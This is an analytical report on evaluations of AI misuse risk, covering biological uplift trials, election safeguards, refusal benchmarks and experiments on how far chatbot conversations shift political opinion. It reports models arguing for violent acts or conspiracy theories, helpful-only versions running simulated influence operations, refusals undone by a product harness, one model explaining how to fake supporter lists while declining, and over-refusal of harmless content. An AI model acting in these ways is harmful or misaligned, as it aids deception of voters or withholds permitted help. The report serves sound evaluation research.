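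The choice of baseline also affects what an uplift figure means. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, and Hong and colleagues removed all AI from their control arm. Both comparisons measure the combined effect of several years of AI progress, not how much one more model adds for someone who can already use last year's models, including downloaded ones that no provider can withdraw. That added uplift is probably smaller, and it is the relevant figure for deciding whether to release a particular model.

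Finally, the laboratory trial had little *statistical power*, the probability of detecting a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rate without AI was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

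### What the null result rules out

The trial still shows that chatbots in mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to do this work within eight weeks. The interval for the main outcome ends at 6.9 percentage points, far below the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for and the 15 points that forecasters expected.

The result does not rule out a doubling of the success rate, because the intervals for the ratio extend to 2.62. If 1,000 people made the attempt and 66 would have succeeded without AI, a doubling would mean 66 more successes. For a weapon that could kill many thousands, even a few of those additional successes would matter.

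The participants' success rates also don't measure a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues made success easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying an equipped laboratory, simplifying some of the work and testing the steps separately. But an attacker could keep trying for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, which the trial prohibited.

The result is least informative about current models. The AI arm mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Newer models may well have overcome one obstacle, wrong sequences and supplies. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 58% on the virology test on which Zhang and colleagues' experts scored 22%, which gives some idea of the change in knowledge. But models already beat experts on such tests before the laboratory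 trial began, and this did little to help the trial's novices. Only another hands-on trial could show whether today's models help novices more. The last trial's results were published six months after its final session, by which time developers had released newer models.

All of these trials concern biology, so they can't settle GAO's claim about bombs and power grids, where the practical skills are quite different.

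### How developers turn results into thresholds

Developers use uplift trials to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI has a high-risk category for models that could substantially help people with little training to create biological threats. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach that category.

A model crosses the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Until this year, a model crossed it if it could give "significant help" to expert-backed teams. Anthropic conceded in April that, read literally, this already described many models,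 because they make such teams generally more productive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new wording, under which a model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

The company applies safeguards without waiting for proof that a model has crossed the lower threshold. It found it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed it, but treated the model as if it had and applied classifiers, access controls and a bug bounty. This is a sensible way to handle low-powered trials. If a developer added safeguards only after a significant result, a trial with too few participants would make a model look safe. If the developer must instead show that uplift is small before going without safeguards, it bears the consequences of a weak trial and can pay for a better one.

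For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on expert judgement than on randomised comparisons. Experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise on protecting crops, graders could not reliably tell general biologists' plans from plant disease specialists' plans when both groups had the model's help. The specialists had a slight advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed.

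In its latest judgement, from November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. This model is the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the model's system card. Participants had 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly misjudged how novel its ideas were.

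If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about seven times faster. Nobody did the task without the model, so this figure is an informed guess. The participants were also guessing when 13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said that they could not have finished in time without the model. Such judgments call for caution, because in the laboratory trial the novices who had no AI were the ones who grew more confident that it would help.

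Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold. But he pointed out that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have counted as crossing it, and he doubted that this method would predict a sudden jump in capability.

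## Whether models agree to write political persuasion

Almost any current language model can write a competent campaign speech, so tests of political misuse mostly measure whether a model complies when the purpose is deceptive. Responses to these requests are harder to score than responses to requests for bomb instructions, because the large providers want their models to agree to write a good deal of political persuasion.

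### What the providers allow and forbid

According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), users may not use Claude to run deceptive campaigns, create fake digital content to influence political debate, commit voter fraud, interfere with voting systems or spread misleading information about how to vote. Anthropic allows ordinary campaign content and tests whether Claude agrees to write it.

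OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated in October, likewise forbids election interference, discouraging people from voting, and deception about the origin of AI content. It keeps the ban on scaled campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but doesn't define how many messages count as "scaled". Campaigns may use ChatGPT for planning, internal briefings, translation and "everyday writing", which presumably includes drafting a speech. Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that this is looser than OpenAI's formal policy, which rules out any use for political campaigning. A grader would therefore accept a campaign speech under the safeguards document but mark it as a violation under the formal policy.

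Other companies had published less when Bernard compared them in June. Google's election statement described no safeguards against deceptive content made with Gemini, Meta's gave no information about safeguards for its AI products, and xAI had no clear election policy.

A high compliance rate with requests for political arguments, such as the 100% in a Yale experiment described in the next section, is therefore not in itself a safety failure. Developers may count refusals as a defect. Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides, some of which ask the model to convince the user of a position. Through the API, Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of these prompts and Mythos 5 refused 5.1%, and the company presents the lower rate as better. A compliance rate is informative about safety only if the test separates requests the policy forbids from those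 it allows.

### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's main election test separates 300 harmful requests, such as those for election misinformation, from 300 legitimate ones, such as those for campaign content. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. If each prompt was run once, Sonnet made one mistake in 600, which could have been a harmful reply or a needless refusal. Opus's 100% score is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1% on harmful requests, by the 3/*n* rule.

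Anthropic also simulated conversations in which a user works step by step towards an influence operation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of these and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. The tests left out the system prompt and monitoring that it adds in its own products.

In July Anthropic introduced a new set of these conversations, so later scores are not comparable with April's. It has 12 scenarios, including psychological targeting of voters, code for cloning an official's voice, and packaging invented election claims as viral posts. Each scenario runs ten times with different simulated users, which makes 120 conversations. The results from September were:

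| Model | Single harmful requests handled safely, API | Long conversations handled appropriately, API | Long conversations handled appropriately, app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | 99.67% | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 88% | 93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 93% | Not offered |

In the long conversations, the models differ by no more than the margins of error, which are about four to six points. The app's system prompt had no clear effect here, although it cut Fable 5.1's harmful replies to general requests by a factor of eleven.

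A score of 90% means about 12 failures in 120 conversations, whether they are spread evenly, one in each scenario, or nearly all come from a single scenario that the model handles badly every time. The second pattern would be worse, because an operator who wanted that kind of help would almost always get it.

In one failure that Anthropic describes, a simulated user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. Mythos 5.1 declined each time, but while declining it described how someone could build such a list. In another test, a user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script because it would work just as well outside the novel.

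Some of the successes are debatable. Anthropic praises Opus 5 for declining to write tweets in which fictional personas react to a debate, because the tweets could be used as templates for fake grassroots support. The test counts this refusal as correct, but a teacher or satirist could also use such tweets, so whether the model should have refused depends on who was asking.

### Campaigns that a model runs by itself

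Before it released Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run an influence operation without a person directing each step. Anthropic reports that its latest models refused nearly every task when their training and safeguards were in place. Without the safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and the company judged that even these two models would still need substantial human direction.

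Anthropic rebuilt the test in July to make it harder. The model now works on several simulated social media platforms, where it obtains accounts, posts, reads the replies and tracks how the posts perform over several weeks. The platforms ban accounts and limit posting, and the operator may change the goal midway. In one scenario the model tries to lower turnout for a candidate by faking grassroots opinion, and in the other it inflames divisions between groups within a country. Each scenario runs eight times at each of three levels of difficulty.

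Anthropic measures ability separately from refusal by using a *helpful-only* version of each model, which has had less safety training. The table gives median scores out of 32 at the hardest level.

| Helpful-only version of | Suppressing turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
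| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1's scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, the higher of its two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build trust with people and change their beliefs over time without their noticing. The company called the result inconclusive because the scores are close to the test's maximum and because other copies of Claude played the audience. The second reason is stronger, because Tier 2 depends on how real people react, and a simulated voter changing its mind after three replies is little evidence of that.

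The fully trained versions refused both scenarios. This suggests they would refuse an operator who announces a plan to suppress votes, but a careful operator would make separate requests, such as a posting schedule one day and a batch of slogans the next. The long conversations described above are closer to that approach, and the models failed in them about one time in ten. The helpful-only scores also give some indication of what an open-weight model of similar ability could do once a user had removed its refusals.

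OpenAI's election statement describes monitoring and account bans but gives no rates from tests of this kind, so outsiders have to make any comparisons between companies.

### Requests that don't mention deception

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison in *InfoOps Bench*. They collect claims from media outlets and official accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, keep those that would do most harm if people believed them, and exclude any that a fact-checking model labels as true. Each week they sample 50 claims. They then ask 17 models from eight providers to write social media posts for these claims, using four wordings of the request. None mentions disinformation or the claim's source.

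The researchers count a model as complying if its post repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse, but not if the post removes the harmful part. They also asked for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and about 50 well-documented statements critical of China.

| Model | State claims | Uncontroversial facts | Statements critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
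| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

The gap between the first two columns is Youden's J in percentage points. It is about 60 for the Claude models, 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 35 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 5 for Ministral 14B, which wrote nearly everything it was asked to. The Claude models' low rate on state claims comes partly from general caution about politics. Some of that apparent caution comes from the grading, because Haiku tended to add advice about journalism ethics to harmless posts and the grader treated this as weakening the claim.

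The grading model disagreed with human labels in about one case in 13. Errors at that rate could explain much of the 9% for Haiku, but not the gap between 9% and 91%. The claims also include predictions and slanted opinions, such as that Ukraine cannot win. Someone who sincerely believes this can legally post it, so part of what *InfoOps Bench* counts as compliance is ordinary political speech that happens to suit a government.

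Even so, the result shows how much a test's outcome depends on whether the requests reveal their purpose. Opus 5 handled all 300 of Anthropic's harmful election requests safely, yet it relayed state claims in 13% of its replies. The plainest of the four wordings, a bare request for a post, had the highest compliance rate, so an influence operator doesn't need to bypass safeguards if the request looks ordinary.

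The purpose a user states can affect refusals more than the content of the request. *DeflectBench* (2026) asks four models to write misleading arguments, such as personal attacks and changes of subject, about 80 different claims. The average refusal rate ranged only from 19% to 30% across claims. When the request began with the user saying they were running a political campaign, two of the models refused 85% and 100% of the time, and the other two almost never did. Refusals fell sharply when the user posed as a coach who wanted a demonstration. If models behave this way, people who truthfully say they work for a campaign get less help than people who hide it.

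*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports a smaller test of more openly harmful requests. ChatGPT complied with 8 of 18 requests (44.4%) concerning disinformation and censorship, including requests for voter suppression content and networks of automated accounts. The test shows that such failures happen, but the sample is too small to estimate their rate precisely, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 69%.

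### The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation

Political persuasion can also lead to physical harm, as when a recruiter talks someone into joining a terrorist group. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) examined this in *It's the Thought that Counts*. Their Attempt to Persuade Evaluation has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as mass murder and human trafficking.

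The model under test is told to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who initially disagrees with the statement (a belief of 20 or less on a scale of 0 to 100). The two exchange messages for three rounds. A third model classifies whether each message from the model under test attempts to persuade, and the *StrongREJECT* grader identifies refusals.

The test scores only whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. Researchers can't ethically try to talk real people into violence, and a simulated user's change of mind is poor evidence of how a person would respond. An argument that fails with one listener may also work on another. Scoring only the attempt means that a weak paragraph counts as much as a compelling one. Kowal and colleagues also tried to grade the strength of attempts, but the grading model could not reliably distinguish fine degrees.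 It agreed with human labels 84% of the time on whether the model had made an attempt at all.

GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 clearly harmful topics. When the researchers had the user ask for direct help with the same acts instead, GPT-4o refused all 100 requests. Its safety training seems to have covered requests for help with harmful acts much better than requests to argue for them. The 59% rate is fairly robust to the choice of grader. Tests with five graders and two simulated users gave rates from 56% to 74%.

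These models are now old. FAR.AI, which ran the test, disclosed its findings to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made far fewer attempts at harmful persuasion. In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues published a rerun, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had done so 35% of the time.

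Gemini attempted persuasion on about 90% of these topics when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. Removing two sentences from the prompt, one that called the exchange a research study and one that urged the model to try its hardest, lowered the rate to 75%. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every reasoning setting. Developers can therefore fix this failure, but judging by Gemini's record, a fix in one version may not carry over to the next.

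According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was better at manipulating people. Kowal and colleagues argue that it probably was better, because the odds of a change of belief roughly doubled on average. But the error bars were wide enough to include no change in the odds, so Google's reading is safer.

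The conspiracy topics matter more for politics than the violent ones, and the improvement on them is much smaller. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or against human control of AI. In a student project that repeated part of the test, Begmuratov found that four open-weight models argued for 85–100% of the conspiracy theories.

### When added instructions weaken a refusal

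Many people use a model through another company's product, which adds its own instructions. *Enmo Safety*, a study from the chipmaker Intel (Khan, K. S. et al., November 2026), tested a *harness*, software placed around a model to add safety guidance and check its replies. An AI model proposed changes to the harness after failures, and a change took effect only if it passed a test on separate prompts.

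Without the harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all 75 harmful requests in each of three runs. With the revised harness, about six of its 225 replies (2.7%) were harmful. These were all either persuasive political misinformation or professional advice framed as fiction. The researchers traced the problem to instructions meant to reduce over-refusal, which told the model not to refuse requests outside a list of serious harms that did not include misinformation. After they named every category of harm and limited the permissive instructions, they found no harmful replies to a new set of requests.

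Only two requests went from a safe reply to a harmful one by majority vote over the three runs, and the change was not statistically significant. In a second model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the extra harmful replies also covered physical harm. The study is better evidence of how a refusal can disappear than of how often it does. A product designer who lists the obvious dangers, such as weapons and child abuse, can easily omit political deception and so permit it by accident.

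### Who draws the line between advocacy and manipulation

A test of whether models refuse harmful political persuasion cannot determine which persuasion counts as harmful. *Safety for Whom* (2026), which studies how to train models to refuse harmful political persuasion, describes that boundary as "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". At present each company makes that choice for its own users.

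The argument for stricter rules is that deception usually can't be seen in the text, and if a provider waits for proof that the speakers are invented, the posts will already be online. The provider can see volume, though, so a limit on mass campaign messaging catches fake crowds without anyone having to judge whether a message is sincere. The limit also accounts for the lower cost of campaigns that use models. When a campaign had to pay a hundred writers, any of them might object or talk to a journalist, and using a model removes that check.

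Those who favour looser rules can reply that strict ones mainly affect honest people. A government propaganda office can switch to a model that writes nearly everything, such as Ministral 14B, while a town council candidate who can't afford a speechwriter is more likely to accept the refusal. Broadly cautious models also refuse to write things nobody objects to, as the Claude models' compliance rate of about 70% on plain facts suggests.

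Another concern is who benefits when a company decides which political topics are too sensitive. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 96% of the uncontroversial facts but only 18% of the documented statements critical of China. With Kimi K3, the provider's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests involving these critical statements before the model could answer. This censorship would have looked like safety on a test that counted only refusals of state propaganda.

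American companies face the opposite accusation, that their models are biased against conservatives, and both OpenAI and Anthropic include refusals in their measures of political bias. Bernard doubts that refusals are a sign of bias, because a model that refuses both sides equally is unhelpful but fair. He is right about uniform refusals, and this is a good reason to report refusals and even-handedness separately, as Anthropic does. But a model that refuses one side more often is biased, and only paired prompts can reveal this.

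Strict refusal is most justified for content that is wrong whoever sends it, such as a false polling date or an invented quotation from a real candidate. A model can often recognise such content from the request alone, and refusing it does little to inconvenience honest users. Account monitoring works better for true or arguable messages, where refusals mostly inconvenience people who would have signed the text with their own names.

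Legislators could take part of the decision away from the companies. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US Senate bill that would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The duty would fall on whoever distributes the content, and Bernard notes that neither this bill nor another that OpenAI backs appears to place any burden on the companies whose models produce such content.

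## Experiments on how far AI conversations move political opinion

Since 2024, four large research projects have tested whether conversations with a language model change political opinions, with roughly 100,000 participants, mostly in Britain and the United States. The conversations moved opinion in all four, usually by more than an advertisement or a human persuader did. Where researchers asked participants again later, most of the change had faded.

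### Measuring a change of opinion

In the usual design, participants rate a policy or a candidate. Software then assigns them at random either to a conversation with a model that argues for one side or to a control group that gets no political argument. Afterwards everyone gives a second rating, and the persuasive effect is

*effect = mean final rating after the persuasive conversation − mean final rating in the control group*.

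The control group is needed because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, even when nothing has persuaded them. Without it, some opponents would be wrongly counted as persuaded.

The first rating doesn't appear in the formula, but adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise, because most differences between people's final opinions existed before the conversation. If first and final ratings have a correlation of *ρ*, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by *1 − ρ²*. With *ρ* = 0.9, the variance falls to 19% of its original size, about the same as it would with five times as many participants.

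Three of the projects report shifts on a scale from 0 to 100. The fourth, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), counts everyone who expresses support for a policy as 1 and everyone else as 0, so an effect of 0.20 means 20 more supporters per 100 people. Researchers often call both units "percentage points", but the two are not comparable. Suppose everyone moves up the scale by 5 points and any rating above 50 counts as support. Support then rises by 20 percentage points if 20 in 100 people started between 45 and 50, but doesn't rise at all if nobody started there.

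A headline could report either the average change in rating or the share of opponents who switched sides, and the two numbers can differ widely. In the British experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved the average rating by about 13 points, and 48% of the people who had opposed the position it argued for ended up supporting it.

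### Voters and candidates

In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants before three national elections to talk to a chatbot arguing for one of the candidates. The US experiment involved more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

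Familiarity may explain part of the difference. Most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years, which left a chatbot little to add. Two results reported in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* fit this explanation. People who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, and the largest shift came in a test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few voters have settled views.

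Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched, and about one in 25 in the United States, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). He added that these were stated intentions rather than actual votes.

### Comparison with campaign advertisements

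Waldron reports that the pro-Harris effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Chen and colleagues object to such comparisons because the advertisements were tested on different people under different conditions, so they tested AI conversations and advertisements in the same experiment.

In August 2025, researchers recruited 12,988 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the issue with one of four models, all of which argued as instructed in every conversation. The models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5, so a conversation won over about seven more people per 100 than the video did.

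The second issue was whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and the models argued against it. A technical fault turned the video into a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used the video's effect from one of their earlier studies. That effect was 0.097, or 0.059 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The models' effect of 0.136 was larger than both, but the researchers had set out to avoid this kind of comparison across studies.

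The immigration result shows that a campaign would gain more from one conversation with the model than from one viewing of the video, provided it could get people to do either. But even this result doesn't show that AI argues better than people do, because a typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the model, several times what a speaker can say in under a minute.

A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on 6,157 people, bringing the total to seven models and 19,145 people. The models always argued against the participant's existing view. The Claude model came first on both issues in both experiments. In the August experiment, on immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.224, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.209, GPT-4.1 0.190 and Grok 4 0.188. The standard errors were about 0.013, so chance could easily have changed the order of models with adjacent scores. The gap between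 the highest and lowest scores is more reliable. In November, on the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.167 and Grok 4 scored 0.107, a gap of about three standard errors.

All the models in the second experiment were more persuasive when they argued for the more liberal position. Each person's opinion determined which argument they got, so the researchers can't tell whether the models argue the liberal side better or whether the people who started out opposed to it were easier to move.

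### Comparison with expert persuaders

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 participants held text conversations with either a model or a person, without being told which. Conversation gave the human persuaders a much better chance against the models than a short video does. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and the control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

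The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the questions they expected to argue best, had about eight paid hours for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned and spent about eight hours using a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

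| Human persuaders | Their effect, in scale points | AI's lead over them, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The leads in the last two rows come from different calculations, which is partly why coaching looks almost useless there. The 4.6-point lead comes from an analysis that pools three experiments, while the 4.1-point lead compares debaters and AI within one. The second method puts the AI's lead over uncoached debaters at 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own improvement of 1.0 point could have been due to chance. The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, and none of the 275 people reached the AI's average.

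In the fourth experiment, the persuader tried to get participants to donate to the charity Save the Children. Participants had received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

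That is over three times as much, but the ratio is imprecise. The 95% interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could plausibly be two or ten. The difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is more precisely estimated. It is also useful evidence that people weren't just choosing a more agreeable survey answer, though giving up some of an unexpected £1 is very different from changing a vote.

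### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest of the four projects, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes these conversations change opinions. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and what information it had about the participant.

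Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's main training adding about 1.6 points. Later training by developers could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, are thought to be the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. A routine update can therefore change how companies rank.

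The researchers also trained directly for persuasion. One method had open-weight models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no clear difference. The other used a reward model, similar to those used in safety training, that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for the open-weight models, but only 0.6 to a baseline of 9.8 for models from leading companies.

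The gain for open-weight models matters most for misuse. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, from roughly 6 points to 9, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported in the preprint. That is probably the source of their headline figure of a 51% gain from training, and it put the small model level with the older GPT-4o. A propaganda office could train a model the same way without any provider noticing, but it would need tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which are expensive to collect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues withheld most transcripts from their later experiments, partly because other people could use them for such training.

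Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender, party and other details. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. People who worry about political *microtargeting*, the tailoring of messages to individuals, often assume a far larger gain.

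The size of the study explains how it could detect so small an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two groups, a study needs about

*n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²*

people in each group, where *σ* is the spread of final ratings that the first ratings don't explain. If *σ* were 15 points (an invented figure), a difference of 0.43 would take about 19,000 people per group.

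*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' results hardly conflict with this on tailoring, but they do on interaction. In their study, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking with the model moved them 2.9 points more. They describe the earlier studies as smaller, and a smaller study could have missed a gain of that size, which may explain the disagreement.

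### Why the number of claims seems to matter

The conditions that made models more persuasive in the 2025 study usually also made them state more facts, or what looked like facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call *information density*. Across the instructions they compared, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship appears positive but its strength is very uncertain.

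Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested the idea in their 2026 experiments by holding the AI to roughly human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

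This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write in the time available. The evidence that the claims themselves persuade people is weaker, because the limit also cut the number of words and gave people longer to think of objections. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers put both in one statistical model. But coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies that coached debaters made fewer than five. The slowed AI made 12 and only tied with them, so skilled people apparently persuade more with each claim.

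### The conflict over telling a model to use information

Telling a model to supply more claims made it more persuasive in the 2025 study. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It was the most effective of the eight instructions tested. Two popular techniques did worse than the bare instruction: deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views, and moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values.

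Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt in their August experiment and found no overall gain. Their results for each model, converted to supporters gained per 100 people, were:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
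| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive. The evidence is stronger for the GPT result. Each August figure has a standard error of about 1.2, so the fall for GPT-4.1 is too large to be explained by chance, while the gains for Claude and Grok could easily be due to chance. The November figures are less certain, but they also show a fall for GPT-5.

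Noise alone does not explain the missing overall gain. In August, a 27% improvement would have added about 3.6 supporters per 100 on the minimum wage and 5.7 on immigration. The actual differences were +0.6 and −1.4, with standard errors of roughly 1.3 and 1.6, assuming the groups are independent.

The choice of issues is a more plausible cause of the different results than the units. The British study averaged over hundreds of positions, many of them obscure, whereas Americans have heard the main facts about the minimum wage many times. The units could matter because extra facts might move many people slightly without turning them into supporters. But Chen and colleagues also measured movement along their five-point scale, and conversations with more explicit sources and numbers produced no larger shifts there either.

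The models also differ, and the most important difference may be how they respond to the plain prompt. With that prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to take concrete action, such as calling their state representative, and opinions shifted more in conversations where it did this more. An instruction to concentrate on evidence could have displaced this more effective tactic. It is uncertain whether the urging caused the larger shifts, though, since a model may suggest calling a representative only once the user has started to agree.

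Lin and colleagues' study seems to support the view that information makes chatbots persuasive, because their chatbots became far less persuasive when told not to use facts. Chen and colleagues reply that banning facts may make a model worse at conversation generally. The result also does not show whether a model that already uses some facts would become more persuasive by adding more.

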